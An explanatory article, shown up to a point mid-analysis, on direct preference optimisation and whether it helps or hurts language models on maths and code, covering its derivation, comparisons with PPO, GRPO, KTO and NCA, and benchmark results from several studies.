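# Does direct preference optimisation transfer from open conversation to multi-step reasoning?

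## What is direct preference optimisation, and what changes when the task is reasoning?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for training a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler replacement for the reinforcement learning then used to fit chat assistants to human preferences. DPO needs no separate reward model and no text generation during training, and it soon became popular for chat assistants. In 2024, however, several groups reported that it could lower accuracy on mathematics and code. Most explanations since then trace the problem to either a particular term in DPO's loss or the training data.

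### Learning from preferences

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response $y$, written $\pi(y\mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Here $\pi$ is the model, which is called a policy in reinforcement learning.

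After pre-training a model on a large body of text, developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate those answers token by token. Good answers are expensive to write, and Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that comparisons typically cost less. So in the next stage, the fine-tuned model generates two responses to a prompt and a labeller picks the better one. Researchers denote the chosen response by $y_w$, for "wins", and the rejected response by $y_l$, for "loses".

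The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns these choices into numbers. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\frac{\exp r(x,y_w)}{\exp r(x,y_w)+\exp r(x,y_l)}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

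If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% probability, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% probability. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, and the derivation of DPO depends on this.

In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers next train a reward model $r_\phi$. This is a second network, often a copy of the fine-tuned model with an added layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises $-\log\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l))$ over the collected pairs, which makes the observed choices as probable as possible under Bradley-Terry. The language model then practises against this reward:

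$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model that SFT produced. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the trained model's own responses, measures how far the trained model has moved from that copy. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this movement. A reward model is accurate only on text like that in its training data, so without the penalty the trained model would find odd responses that score well by mistake. The penalty also keeps the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

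### From the penalised objective to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues start from the same objective and solve it on paper. Writing out the divergence and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right].$$

Now define a new distribution that reweights the reference model by the exponential of the reward:

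$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right).$$

With this definition the quantity to minimise equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is zero, its minimum, only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, equally probable under the reference model, with rewards 1 and 0. The optimal policy gives the better response a probability of 73% at $\beta=1$ and more than 99.99% at $\beta=0.1$.

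This solution is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But the equation also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses in a pair. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference of rewards, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and maximising the likelihood of the observed choices yields the DPO loss:

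$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The score that this formula assigns to a response, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, is its implicit reward. The margin is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's. Computing the loss for one pair takes four log-probabilities, one for each response under each of the two models. Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$ by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

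At the start of training, the trained model equals the reference model, so both log-ratios for a preference pair are zero and the loss is $\log 2\approx0.693$. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and training moves the log-ratio to $+1$ for the chosen response, which makes it about 2.7 times as probable as before, and to $-1$ for the rejected one. The implicit rewards are then $+0.1$ and $-0.1$, the margin is 0.2, $\sigma(0.2)\approx0.550$, and the loss is $-\log 0.550\approx0.598$. Log-ratios of $-4$ for the chosen response and $-6$ for the rejected one would give the same margin and the same loss, so the loss can fall while the chosen response becomes less probable, an effect known as likelihood displacement.

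The gradient shows what a single update does:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(-\text{margin})\;\nabla_\theta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right].$$

Each update pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, with a weight that shrinks as the margin grows. The weight is 0.5 at the start and 0.45 in the worked example. It falls below 0.05 once the margin reaches 3, which at $\beta=0.1$ means a gap of 30 between the log-ratios. Because log-probabilities add up over tokens, two 300-token responses reach that gap if each token of the chosen one becomes about 5% more probable and each token of the rejected one about 5% less. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

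DPO's loss has no explicit penalty for moving away from the reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the constraint as implicit, since the reference model is part of the log-ratios. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, in theory, implicit rewards can represent any reward function if the reference model gives every response some probability, up to an additive constant that does not affect Bradley-Terry preferences. The equivalence is weaker with a finite set of pairs, as Zeng and colleagues show with an example from earlier work. A prompt has three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third zero, and the data contain a single preference, for the first over the second. RLHF puts all the probability on the first answer. DPO's loss reaches its minimum as soon as the second answer has zero probability and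 the first has some, so the third answer may end up with most of the probability even though the data contain no information about it.

### A chat pair and a reasoning pair

In the original experiments, Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO only on open-ended text, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. They trained models to continue film reviews in a positive tone, summarise Reddit posts and answer single queries from a dataset of 170,000 dialogues. On summarisation, GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the standard reinforcement learning algorithm. None of these tasks has a single correct answer, so the results don't show how DPO performs on tasks that do.

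Zeng and colleagues give a typical chat pair, in which a student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen response suggests a polite apology with a new deadline, and the rejected response suggests telling the professor that the student was busy. Both answer the question, and the student could use either. Labellers prefer the first for its tone, but hundreds of other polite replies would have been just as good.

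Now suppose the task is a word problem: pens cost £2 for a pack of three, and a notebook costs £5; what do twelve pens and a notebook cost? One solution divides twelve by three to get four packs, multiplies by £2 to get £8, and adds £5 to reach £13. Another also finds four packs, but multiplies by £3 instead of £2 to get £12, and adds £5 to reach £17. The written intermediate steps are called a chain of thought. Many chains, with different steps and wording, lead to £13, but any other final answer is wrong.

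In reasoning tasks, a program can judge a solution without anyone stating a preference. It can compare the final number with a stored answer or run code against unit tests, and the result is called a verifiable reward. This reward is usually binary. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines it as 1 if the answer matches and 0 otherwise. Some versions are more graded. Zeng and colleagues describe a reproduction of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 that gave 2 points for a full match, subtracted 1.5 for a mismatch and 2 for a missing or unreadable answer, and scored the format separately. To build pairs for DPO, a developer samples several solutions to each problem, checks them, and pairs a correct one with an incorrect one. Problems that the model always or never solves produce no pairs.

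The Bradley-Terry assumption runs into different problems on conversation and reasoning data. In conversation it can fail because people disagree. Zeng and colleagues describe three labellers, each with a consistent ranking of three answers, whose pooled votes prefer the first answer to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, each time by two to one. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle. Correctness labels cannot form a cycle, since every correct solution beats every incorrect one. But because that preference holds every time, no finite reward gap fits the data exactly, as $\sigma$ reaches 1 only when the gap is infinite. Chat data also have this problem, because most pairs carry a single label, but the underlying preference is assumed to be a matter of degree.

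A further difficulty is that reasoning takes several steps, and standard DPO does not score them separately. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes text generation as a decision process in which the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far and the action is the next token. It distinguishes outcome-based rewards, which score the final result, from process-based rewards, which score the intermediate steps and for which developers train process reward models. Standard DPO compares outcomes, giving each response one score and pushing down every token in the rejected response equally.

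The two solutions to the pens problem open in the same way. If their openings match token for token, the shared text contributes equally to both log-probabilities, so it drops out of the margin along with its gradient, and DPO compares only what follows. This suits reasoning data because the shared steps are often correct and should keep their probability. But separately sampled solutions rarely match word for word for long. If the losing solution finds the four packs in slightly different words, training lowers the probability of that correct step along with that of the mistake. It also lowers the probability of the last line, although 12 plus 5 is indeed 17. The error in the middle makes the final answer wrong even though the other steps are valid, and the label does not show where the error is. The professor's email has no comparable dependence between sentences, because a rude sentence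 does not make the next one false.

### Stored samples and fresh samples

Two further distinctions recur in the later evidence, and writers often treat them as one. The first is whether the responses come from the model being trained (on-policy) or from another model or an earlier version of the same one (off-policy). The second is whether training uses a fixed set of responses collected beforehand (offline) or generates new ones as it proceeds (online).

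DPO as first published is offline, so the training responses stay fixed while the model changes. In the recommended recipe, the SFT model generates the response pairs and is also the starting point of training, so the data are on-policy at the first update and gradually become off-policy. A developer who uses a public dataset generated by another model starts off-policy. For that case, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning on the chosen responses and using the result as the reference model, which reduces the mismatch but does not remove it.

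The DPO loss can also be used with fresh pairs. A developer can sample from the current model, check or judge the responses, update the model, and sample again. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) studies both this online form of DPO and a semi-online one, in which the model that generates the samples receives the new weights only at intervals. So when a study reports that "DPO" failed on mathematics, the term may refer to the loss, the use of a fixed dataset, or both.

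### PPO and GRPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) was the standard algorithm for RLHF, and DPO is usually compared with it. At each round the model generates responses, and a reward model or a checker scores them. A second network, the value model, estimates at each token how much reward to expect from there on. The difference between the actual result and this estimate is the token's advantage, which is positive if the result was better than expected. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, but it clips the change. With a clipping parameter of 0.2, for example, an update gains nothing by raising a token's probability more than 20%. A penalty at each token keeps the model near the reference model. PPO needs a lot of memory and computation because the value model is usually about as large as the language model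 itself. The value model is also hard to train well when the only reward arrives at the last token.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, removes the value model. For each question it samples a group of responses, 64 in the original work, and measures each against the others:

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

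If one response in a group of four is correct and the reward is 1 or 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct response gets an advantage of about $+1.73$ and each incorrect one about $-0.58$. In the basic version, every token in a response shares the response's advantage. A group in which all responses are right, or all are wrong, provides no learning signal, so *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant that keeps only groups containing at least one of each. GRPO retains PPO's clipping and, in its original form, a KL penalty. *DeepSeekMath* scored its samples with a trained reward model, whose training labels came from checking answers, although people now associate GRPO with verifiable rewards. In that paper, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH,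 a set of competition problems.

*DeepSeekMath* describes these methods with a single formula, in which each one multiplies the gradient of the log-probability of some text by a coefficient. For SFT, the coefficient is 1 and the text comes from the demonstrations. DPO uses a positive coefficient for the chosen response and a negative one of the same size for the rejected response. GRPO uses the advantage, which depends on how the rest of the group performed, and takes its text from the current model. DPO on checked pairs and GRPO therefore both make correct solutions more likely relative to incorrect ones. They differ in how many responses they compare, how they weight them, and how old the samples are.

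### Two meanings of transfer

The question of whether DPO transfers to reasoning can mean two things. The first is whether training a model on conversation pairs improves its mathematics, which tests generalisation from one kind of data to another. The second is whether the method itself works for reasoning when the pairs are built from checked solutions to reasoning problems and the model is tested on problems it has not seen.

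Whether chat preferences improve reasoning and whether the DPO loss works on reasoning pairs are separate questions, and their answers can differ. Preferences for polite emails contain nothing about multiplication, so a model trained on them has no obvious reason to get better at word problems, and it may well get worse if labellers favoured a style that suits long derivations badly. That result would be a reason for caution about using chat data as the last stage of training, but it would leave open whether the DPO loss works on pairs made for reasoning. If training on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions fails, the cause must be the loss, the way the pairs were built, or the age of the samples, since the data is relevant to the task. General preference datasets can mix mathematical prompts with ordinary conversation, so a GSM8K score after training on such a mixture reflects both kinds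 of transfer.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* offers some direct evidence on generalisation between kinds of task. Models trained only on tasks with a verifiable answer, or only on tasks without one, improved little on the other kind and sometimes got worse. The study covered GRPO as well as DPO, so this weak transfer may not be specific to DPO. Results were much better when a model trained on one kind of task was then trained on the other.

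## What did the first tests of DPO on maths and code find?

In a recent comparison, models' scores on maths word problems rose after DPO training on chat data, which suggests that chat preferences do not carry over badly to mathematics. In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) propose a variant of DPO that adjusts $\beta$ during training, and compare it with DPO and nine other methods. They fine-tuned two base models with about 8 billion parameters, Meta's Llama-3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, on chat dialogues. They then trained both on UltraFeedback, a set of about 64,000 general instructions, each with four responses that GPT-4 had rated for quality. To check for damage to other abilities, they also tested every model on the word problems in GSM8K.

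DPO raised the GSM8K score from 49.2% to 55.0% on Llama and from 82.2% to 84.5% on Qwen. SimPO, a variant that drops the reference model, reached 52.5% on Llama and 84.8% on Qwen. ORPO, which merges preference training with SFT, lowered the scores to 44.4% and 67.5%, and SLiC-HF, an older ranking method, lowered them to 46.5% and 80.0%. R-DPO, which adds a penalty for length, lowered Llama's score by almost ten points and raised Qwen's by two. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, so the sampling error is about 1.4 points for a score near 50% and 1 point for a score near 82%. DPO's gain on Llama is well beyond that error, but its gain on Qwen could be partly luck.

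These gains may come from the reasoning in UltraFeedback more than from tone or politeness, since some of its instructions call for reasoning and GPT-4's ratings presumably favour correct, fully worked answers. The starting models also had room to improve because they had been fine-tuned only on chat dialogues. Still, the figures are evidence against the idea that DPO on general preferences usually harms mathematics. The reports of harm came from experiments on preference pairs built specifically for reasoning.

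### The UltraInteract preference trees

*Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees* (Yuan, Cui and colleagues, April 2024) introduced Eurus, a family of open models for mathematics, code and logic, and its training data, UltraInteract. Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2025) published a revised version under the same title at the ICLR conference, with newer base models and a second edition of the data.

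UltraInteract has about 86,000 instructions and 220,000 pairs. The instructions come from existing datasets, mostly with known answers, and the team selected problems that GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to solve. A model breaks each problem into steps and writes them as text or Python code. An interpreter runs the code and returns the output and whether the answer is right. GPT-4, which is given the reference answer, then comments on the attempt. In one example, some children have 7 books each and their teacher brings 8 more, making 78 in all, and the task is to find the number of children, $x$. The first attempt has a sound plan, but its code uses $x$ before defining it, and Python returns an error. After GPT-4's comment on the error, the second attempt gives the right answer, 10.

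A correct attempt ends its branch of the tree, while an incorrect one leads to another turn with the error message and GPT-4's comments attached, up to five turns in total. At each turn the researchers try to pair a correct attempt with an incorrect one. The pairs therefore compare either two first answers to a problem or two attempts to repair an earlier mistake.

Yuan and colleagues took the correct and incorrect attempts from different models. For the correct ones, they sampled 20 attempts at a time, starting with cheaper models and moving up to GPT-4 Turbo if none succeeded. For problems that remained unsolved, they gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the reference solution, in some cases with the numbers masked, and had it write out the steps. The incorrect attempts came from four open models with between 7 and 67 billion parameters, with one picked at random each time. Both the correct and incorrect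 attempts were therefore off-policy, and a model in training could widen the margin between them partly by favouring the way GPT models write. The team discarded code with syntax errors to remove one such shortcut, but differences in style remained.

The training mixture also included chat data. The team first fine-tuned each base model on UltraInteract's 287,000 correct attempts and some chat data. They then ran DPO and two other preference methods, with $\beta=0.1$, for one pass over all 220,000 UltraInteract pairs and 340,000 chat pairs from UltraFeedback, so about three in five pairs were chat.

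### Two losses with an absolute level

DPO's loss depends only on the margin. The other two methods in the study, KTO and NCA, also use the implicit reward, written $r$ here, but they compare each response's reward with a fixed or slowly moving level rather than with the reward of the other response in its pair.

Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) in 2024 and named it after the two psychologists who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO needs only a label of good or bad for each response. On a pair, its loss is the sum of two separate terms:

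$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}}=\lambda_w\big(1-\sigma(r_w-z)\big)+\lambda_l\big(1-\sigma(z-r_l)\big).$$

Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. The reference point $z$ is $\beta$ times an estimate of the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model, and is never negative. The loss decreases as $r_w$ rises above $z$ and as $r_l$ falls below it. The constants $\lambda_w$ and $\lambda_l$ weight the chosen and rejected responses, and Yuan and colleagues gave chosen responses 1.33 times the weight of rejected ones.

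Noise contrastive alignment (NCA) comes from Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*. They start from a guessing game about a single response, which comes either from the reference model or from the ideal policy that maximises the penalised reward. In this set-up $\sigma(r)$ is the estimated probability that the response came from the ideal policy. For a preference pair, the loss becomes

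$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NCA}}=-\log\sigma(r_w)-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-r_w)-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-r_l).$$

The first term pushes the chosen response's reward up, and the second, which has half the weight, pushes it down so that it does not grow without limit. Taken alone, the two terms balance at $r_w=\log 2\approx0.69$, which at $\beta=0.1$ makes the chosen response about a thousand times as probable as under the reference model. If the chosen response's reward falls below zero, the upward push gets stronger. The third term pushes the rejected response's reward down.

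The worked example for DPO shows the difference. In it, log-ratios of $+1$ and $-1$ gave the same DPO loss as log-ratios of $-4$ and $-6$. The NCA loss starts at 1.386 and falls to 1.339 in the first case, but rises slightly to 1.388 in the second, where the chosen response has become less probable. With $z=0$ and weights of 1.33 and 1, the KTO loss starts at 1.165 and falls to 1.107 in the first case and 1.151 in the second, a drop about a quarter as large. KTO protects the chosen response less than NCA does, and at this small scale much of that protection comes from the extra weight on good responses. With equal weights, the KTO losses in the two cases would differ by only 0.003.

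### Results on twelve tests

Yuan and colleagues averaged accuracy over twelve tests. Three involve writing code, and five cover mathematics, from short school problems in SVAMP and ASDiv to university-level questions in TheoremQA. BBH covers mixed reasoning tasks, and IFEval measures whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit. In the two multi-turn tests, the model receives feedback and has five turns to reach a solution. The table compares two fine-tuned models, one based on Mistral-7B and the other on Llama-3-8B, before and after DPO.

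| Test | Mistral-7B, SFT | Mistral-7B, DPO | Llama-3-8B, SFT | Llama-3-8B, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 55.5 | 50.6 | 51.2 | 43.9 |
| MBPP (code) | 59.1 | 52.1 | 57.9 | 50.1 |
| LeetCode (code) | 20.0 | 8.3 | 17.2 | 11.7 |
| GSM-Plus (maths) | 52.1 | 51.0 | 50.7 | 45.3 |
| MATH (maths) | 32.6 | 28.3 | 32.0 | 26.8 |
| TheoremQA (maths) | 20.0 | 20.9 | 21.3 | 21.4 |
| SVAMP (maths) | 82.2 | 78.7 | 82.2 | 54.1 |
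| ASDiv (maths) | 84.1 | 83.8 | 83.7 | 67.5 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 64.6 | 65.0 | 72.4 | 71.3 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 44.0 | 42.5 | 47.1 | 56.7 |
| Multi-turn code | 15.4 | 20.6 | 18.4 | 21.3 |
| Multi-turn maths | 28.4 | 32.4 | 24.5 | 39.2 |
| Average | 46.5 | 44.5 | 46.6 | 42.4 |

DPO lowered the average score by 2.0 points on the Mistral model and 4.2 on the Llama model. With the same preference pairs, KTO raised the averages to 48.8 and 49.4, and NCA raised them to 48.1 and 49.6. DPO lowered all three coding scores on both models, and the LeetCode score fell by more than half on Mistral. KTO and NCA also lowered LeetCode scores somewhat, so part of that drop may come from the data.

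SVAMP fell by 28 points and ASDiv by 16, which together account for about nine-tenths of the net loss in the Llama average. The average of the other ten tests fell only from 39.3 to 38.8. Oddly, scores fell most on the easiest problems, while MATH, which is much harder, lost 5 points. The model might have lost some arithmetic ability, but it might also have changed how it lays out or finishes a short answer. The averages can't distinguish between these explanations, but they make it hard to read the result as a uniform decline in reasoning.

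DPO raised the Llama model's multi-turn mathematics score by nearly 15 points, slightly more than KTO or NCA did. Yuan and colleagues credit part of this improvement to the data, because the fine-tuning stage had used only single-turn data from UltraInteract and the preference stage was the first to include exchanges with feedback. This effect would apply to all three methods.

The same DPO models got better at conversation. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions scored out of ten, the Mistral model rose from 7.15 to 7.38, level with KTO and NCA, and the Llama model rose from 6.82 to 7.44, ahead of both. Training on one mixture of pairs therefore improved chat but lowered most of the mathematics and coding scores. This is the study's most direct evidence that DPO's success in conversation does not guarantee success in reasoning.

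The April 2024 version also included a 70-billion-parameter model based on CodeLlama. Its DPO run failed because the rewards fell towards minus infinity, while KTO raised its average from 57.1 to 58.4 and NCA raised it to 59.0. Such a failure could come from unstable settings or from a problem with the loss, and the study used the same $\beta$ and learning rate for every method.

### How the result changes with the data

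The conference version adds experiments on Llama-3-8B. In one, the team split the trees into single-turn pairs. In another, they rebuilt UltraInteract without GPT responses. Llama models supplied 57% of the new preference responses, Eurus models 28%, and other open models the rest. The team then repeated the fine-tuning and preference stages, first on the new data and then on the original and new data together.

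The last column of the next table shows the average change under DPO, in points, on the nine tests of single-turn reasoning. It excludes IFEval and the multi-turn tests.

| Base model and UltraInteract data | SFT | DPO | KTO | NCA | DPO's change on nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, first edition | 46.5 | 44.5 | 48.8 | 48.1 | −3.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, first edition | 46.6 | 42.4 | 49.4 | 49.6 | −8.5 |
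| Llama-3-8B, first edition, single-turn pairs | 46.6 | 47.1 | 48.1 | 48.6 | −2.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, open-model edition | 49.5 | 49.1 | 51.4 | 49.7 | −3.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, both editions | 50.6 | 51.0 | 52.2 | 50.8 | −0.3 |

With only single-turn pairs, DPO finished slightly above the fine-tuned model on the full average. SVAMP fell to 76.9, compared with 54.1 when multi-turn pairs were included, and ASDiv rose to 85.1. The collapse on these two tests therefore came largely from the multi-turn pairs, or from their interaction with the DPO loss, since KTO and NCA trained on the same trees without a similar collapse. MBPP, LeetCode and MATH still fell by 5 to 8 points.

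On the open-model edition, DPO's full average was 0.4 points below SFT's because gains in instruction following and multi-turn tests offset most of a 3.3-point loss on single-turn reasoning. The SVAMP score again fell by almost ten points. With both editions, the loss on the nine tests nearly disappeared, and DPO's full average was 0.4 points above SFT's and 0.2 above NCA's. KTO was ahead of DPO in every row.

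Any of several differences could have changed the result. The new responses came from models closer to the one in training, which made the data less off-policy. The open-model edition also has fewer instructions, no logic problems and shorter solutions, and the starting model had trained on the new data as well. The experiments do show that the size of DPO's loss depends strongly on the pairs, even with the same base model and the same $\beta$.

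In 2024, Yuan and colleagues first wrote that DPO "hurts the performance" of an instruction-tuned Eurus model, then changed this to "sometimes hurts" in the conference version. The later wording fits the results better, since the overall average fell after DPO in three of the five comparisons and rose slightly in the other two.

### A second negative result and an early positive one

Chen and colleagues also used UltraInteract, this time to train Mixtral-8×7B, a larger model from Mistral, which they first fine-tuned on the chosen responses. DPO then lowered its average over eight reasoning tests from 56.3 to 50.1, while NCA raised it to 57.9. Under DPO, HumanEval fell from 61.0 to 47.6 and SVAMP from 85.9 to 67.3, although LeetCode and TheoremQA rose slightly. This supports the Eurus finding on a different model, but it is not an independent replication, because both papers used the same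 pairs and had two researchers in common.

Their second experiment used a 7-billion-parameter chat model that had not been trained on UltraInteract's solutions. DPO raised its average score slightly, from 24.5 to 25.5, while NCA raised it to 35.7. Such a model can still learn by imitating the chosen solutions, so it gains more from a loss that makes them more probable, and some of NCA's eleven-point gain may amount to late supervised fine-tuning. DPO's effect varied widely across benchmarks, raising the ASDiv score by 10 points but lowering the GSM-Plus score from 28.5 to 12.1. Chen and colleagues recommend NCA for mathematics and code and suggest that DPO may be better suited to tasks such as summarisation and role-play.

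DPO did improve mathematics in another experiment. In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) built pairs from the 7,473 worked solutions in GSM8K's training set. Each prompt contained a question and the correct steps so far, and the chosen response was the next correct step. To make the rejected response, a program copied that step and replaced only its digits, at random. In the pens problem, "4 × £2 = £8" might become "7 × £5 = £1".

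On Falcon2-11B, supervised fine-tuning on these steps raised GSM8K accuracy only from 54.7% to 55.4%. DPO raised it further to 58.9%, or about 46 more of the 1,319 problems. DPO also raised the score on AQuA, a harder algebra test, from 30.7% to 35.0%, although that gain is only 11 of its 254 questions. Scores on science questions barely changed. Lahlou and colleagues also report favourable results with Mistral-7B, and they found that DPO did better than KTO, the opposite of the result in Eurus.

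PORT differs from Eurus in too many ways to show which feature of UltraInteract caused the problem. Its chosen steps are human-written, the two steps in each pair don't differ in style, and its training and main test problems come from the same dataset. It also compares single steps instead of whole attempts. But it does show that offline training on fixed pairs with the standard DPO loss can improve a model's performance in maths.

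### Are correct answers too few?

Yuan and colleagues attribute their result to the number of acceptable answers a task has. During DPO training on the Mistral model, the implicit rewards of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell, a case of likelihood displacement. Under KTO and NCA, the chosen response's reward rose. Since probabilities must sum to one, when both responses in a pair become less likely, responses outside the pair become more likely. A chat prompt has many good answers, and the responses that gain probability may well be among them. A mathematics problem has far more wrong answers than right ones, so on this account the probability is more likely to go to a wrong answer. This account does not explain why both rewards fell.

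The evidence for a link between chosen reward and accuracy is thin. At the end of training on Mistral-7B, the chosen reward was 0.40 under KTO, 0.16 under NCA and −1.26 under DPO, and the average scores followed the same order. With three methods, two unrelated rankings would agree by chance one time in six. The rewards moved in the same directions on Llama-3-8B, but those three runs used the same methods and pairs, so they are not independent tests. NCA also finished slightly ahead of KTO there. The three losses differ in other ways besides their effect on the chosen reward, so even a perfect correlation would not show that raising it improves accuracy. A better experiment would keep the loss and data fixed and change only the chosen reward.

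The fall is also easy to overestimate. At $\beta=0.1$, a reward of −1.26 means a log-ratio of −12.6, so a typical chosen response had become about 300,000 times less probable. Over 1,000 tokens, though, that is a drop of only about 1.3% per token. Long responses have tiny probabilities to begin with, and small changes in wording preferences are enough to lower them this much.

The claim that correct answers are few is true of final answers but less obviously true of solutions. In the pens problem, a model's accuracy depends on the combined probability of all the chains of reasoning that lead to £13. The chosen response in an UltraInteract pair is one of these chains, usually written by a GPT model. A model could become less likely to produce that text and still solve the problem more often in its own words.

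## Why can DPO make correct solutions less likely, and which losses prevent it?

DPO's loss allows correct solutions to become less likely because it depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, which can widen while both lose probability, as it did in the Eurus experiments. Training could also widen the margin by making the chosen response more likely, but the way a model's parameters link similar responses can make that response less likely instead. Several modified losses counteract this effect. It is harder to establish whether the fall in probability is also what lowers accuracy.

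### One margin, two outcomes

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a problem a probability of 0.5, a wrong answer A 0.3 and another wrong answer B 0.2. The training data contain one pair, in which the correct answer is chosen and A is rejected. After training, the three probabilities are 0.4, 0.05 and 0.55. With $\beta=1$, the margin is

$$\log\frac{0.4}{0.5}-\log\frac{0.05}{0.3}\approx-0.22+1.79=1.57,$$

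and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.189. Yet the correct answer is less probable than before, and the most likely answer is now B, an error that training never penalised.

The loss would be almost the same if the probabilities were 0.76, 0.10 and 0.14, because the correct answer would again be about eight times as probable as A. Which outcome training reaches depends on how the model produces the probabilities. A model computes a score, or logit, for each answer, exponentiates the scores and scales the results to sum to one. If each score were a separate parameter, every update would raise the correct answer's score, lower A's by the same amount and leave B's unchanged, so the correct answer would gain probability at every step.

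In a language model, all the scores depend on the same parameters, so an update that separates the correct answer from A also changes B's score. Suppose each update lowers A's score by one unit and raises B's by 2.57 for every unit it adds to the correct answer's. The correct answer's probability then rises to about 0.51 before falling to 0.4, at which point A's probability has fallen to 0.05 and B's has risen to 0.55.

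### How overlap pulls the chosen response down

The same thing can happen with whole responses. Let $g_w$ be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, which gives the direction in which to change the parameters to make that response more probable. Let $g_l$ be the gradient for the rejected response. DPO gives the two gradients the same weight, so a small update moves the parameters along $g_w-g_l$. The log-probabilities then change approximately in proportion to

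$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w)\propto\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l,\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l)\propto g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2.$$

The inner product $g_w\cdot g_l$ measures how much the two gradients overlap. If it is zero, the update makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable. As it grows, the part of the update that makes the rejected response less probable also reduces the chosen response's probability by a larger amount. Once $g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$, the chosen response becomes less probable overall.

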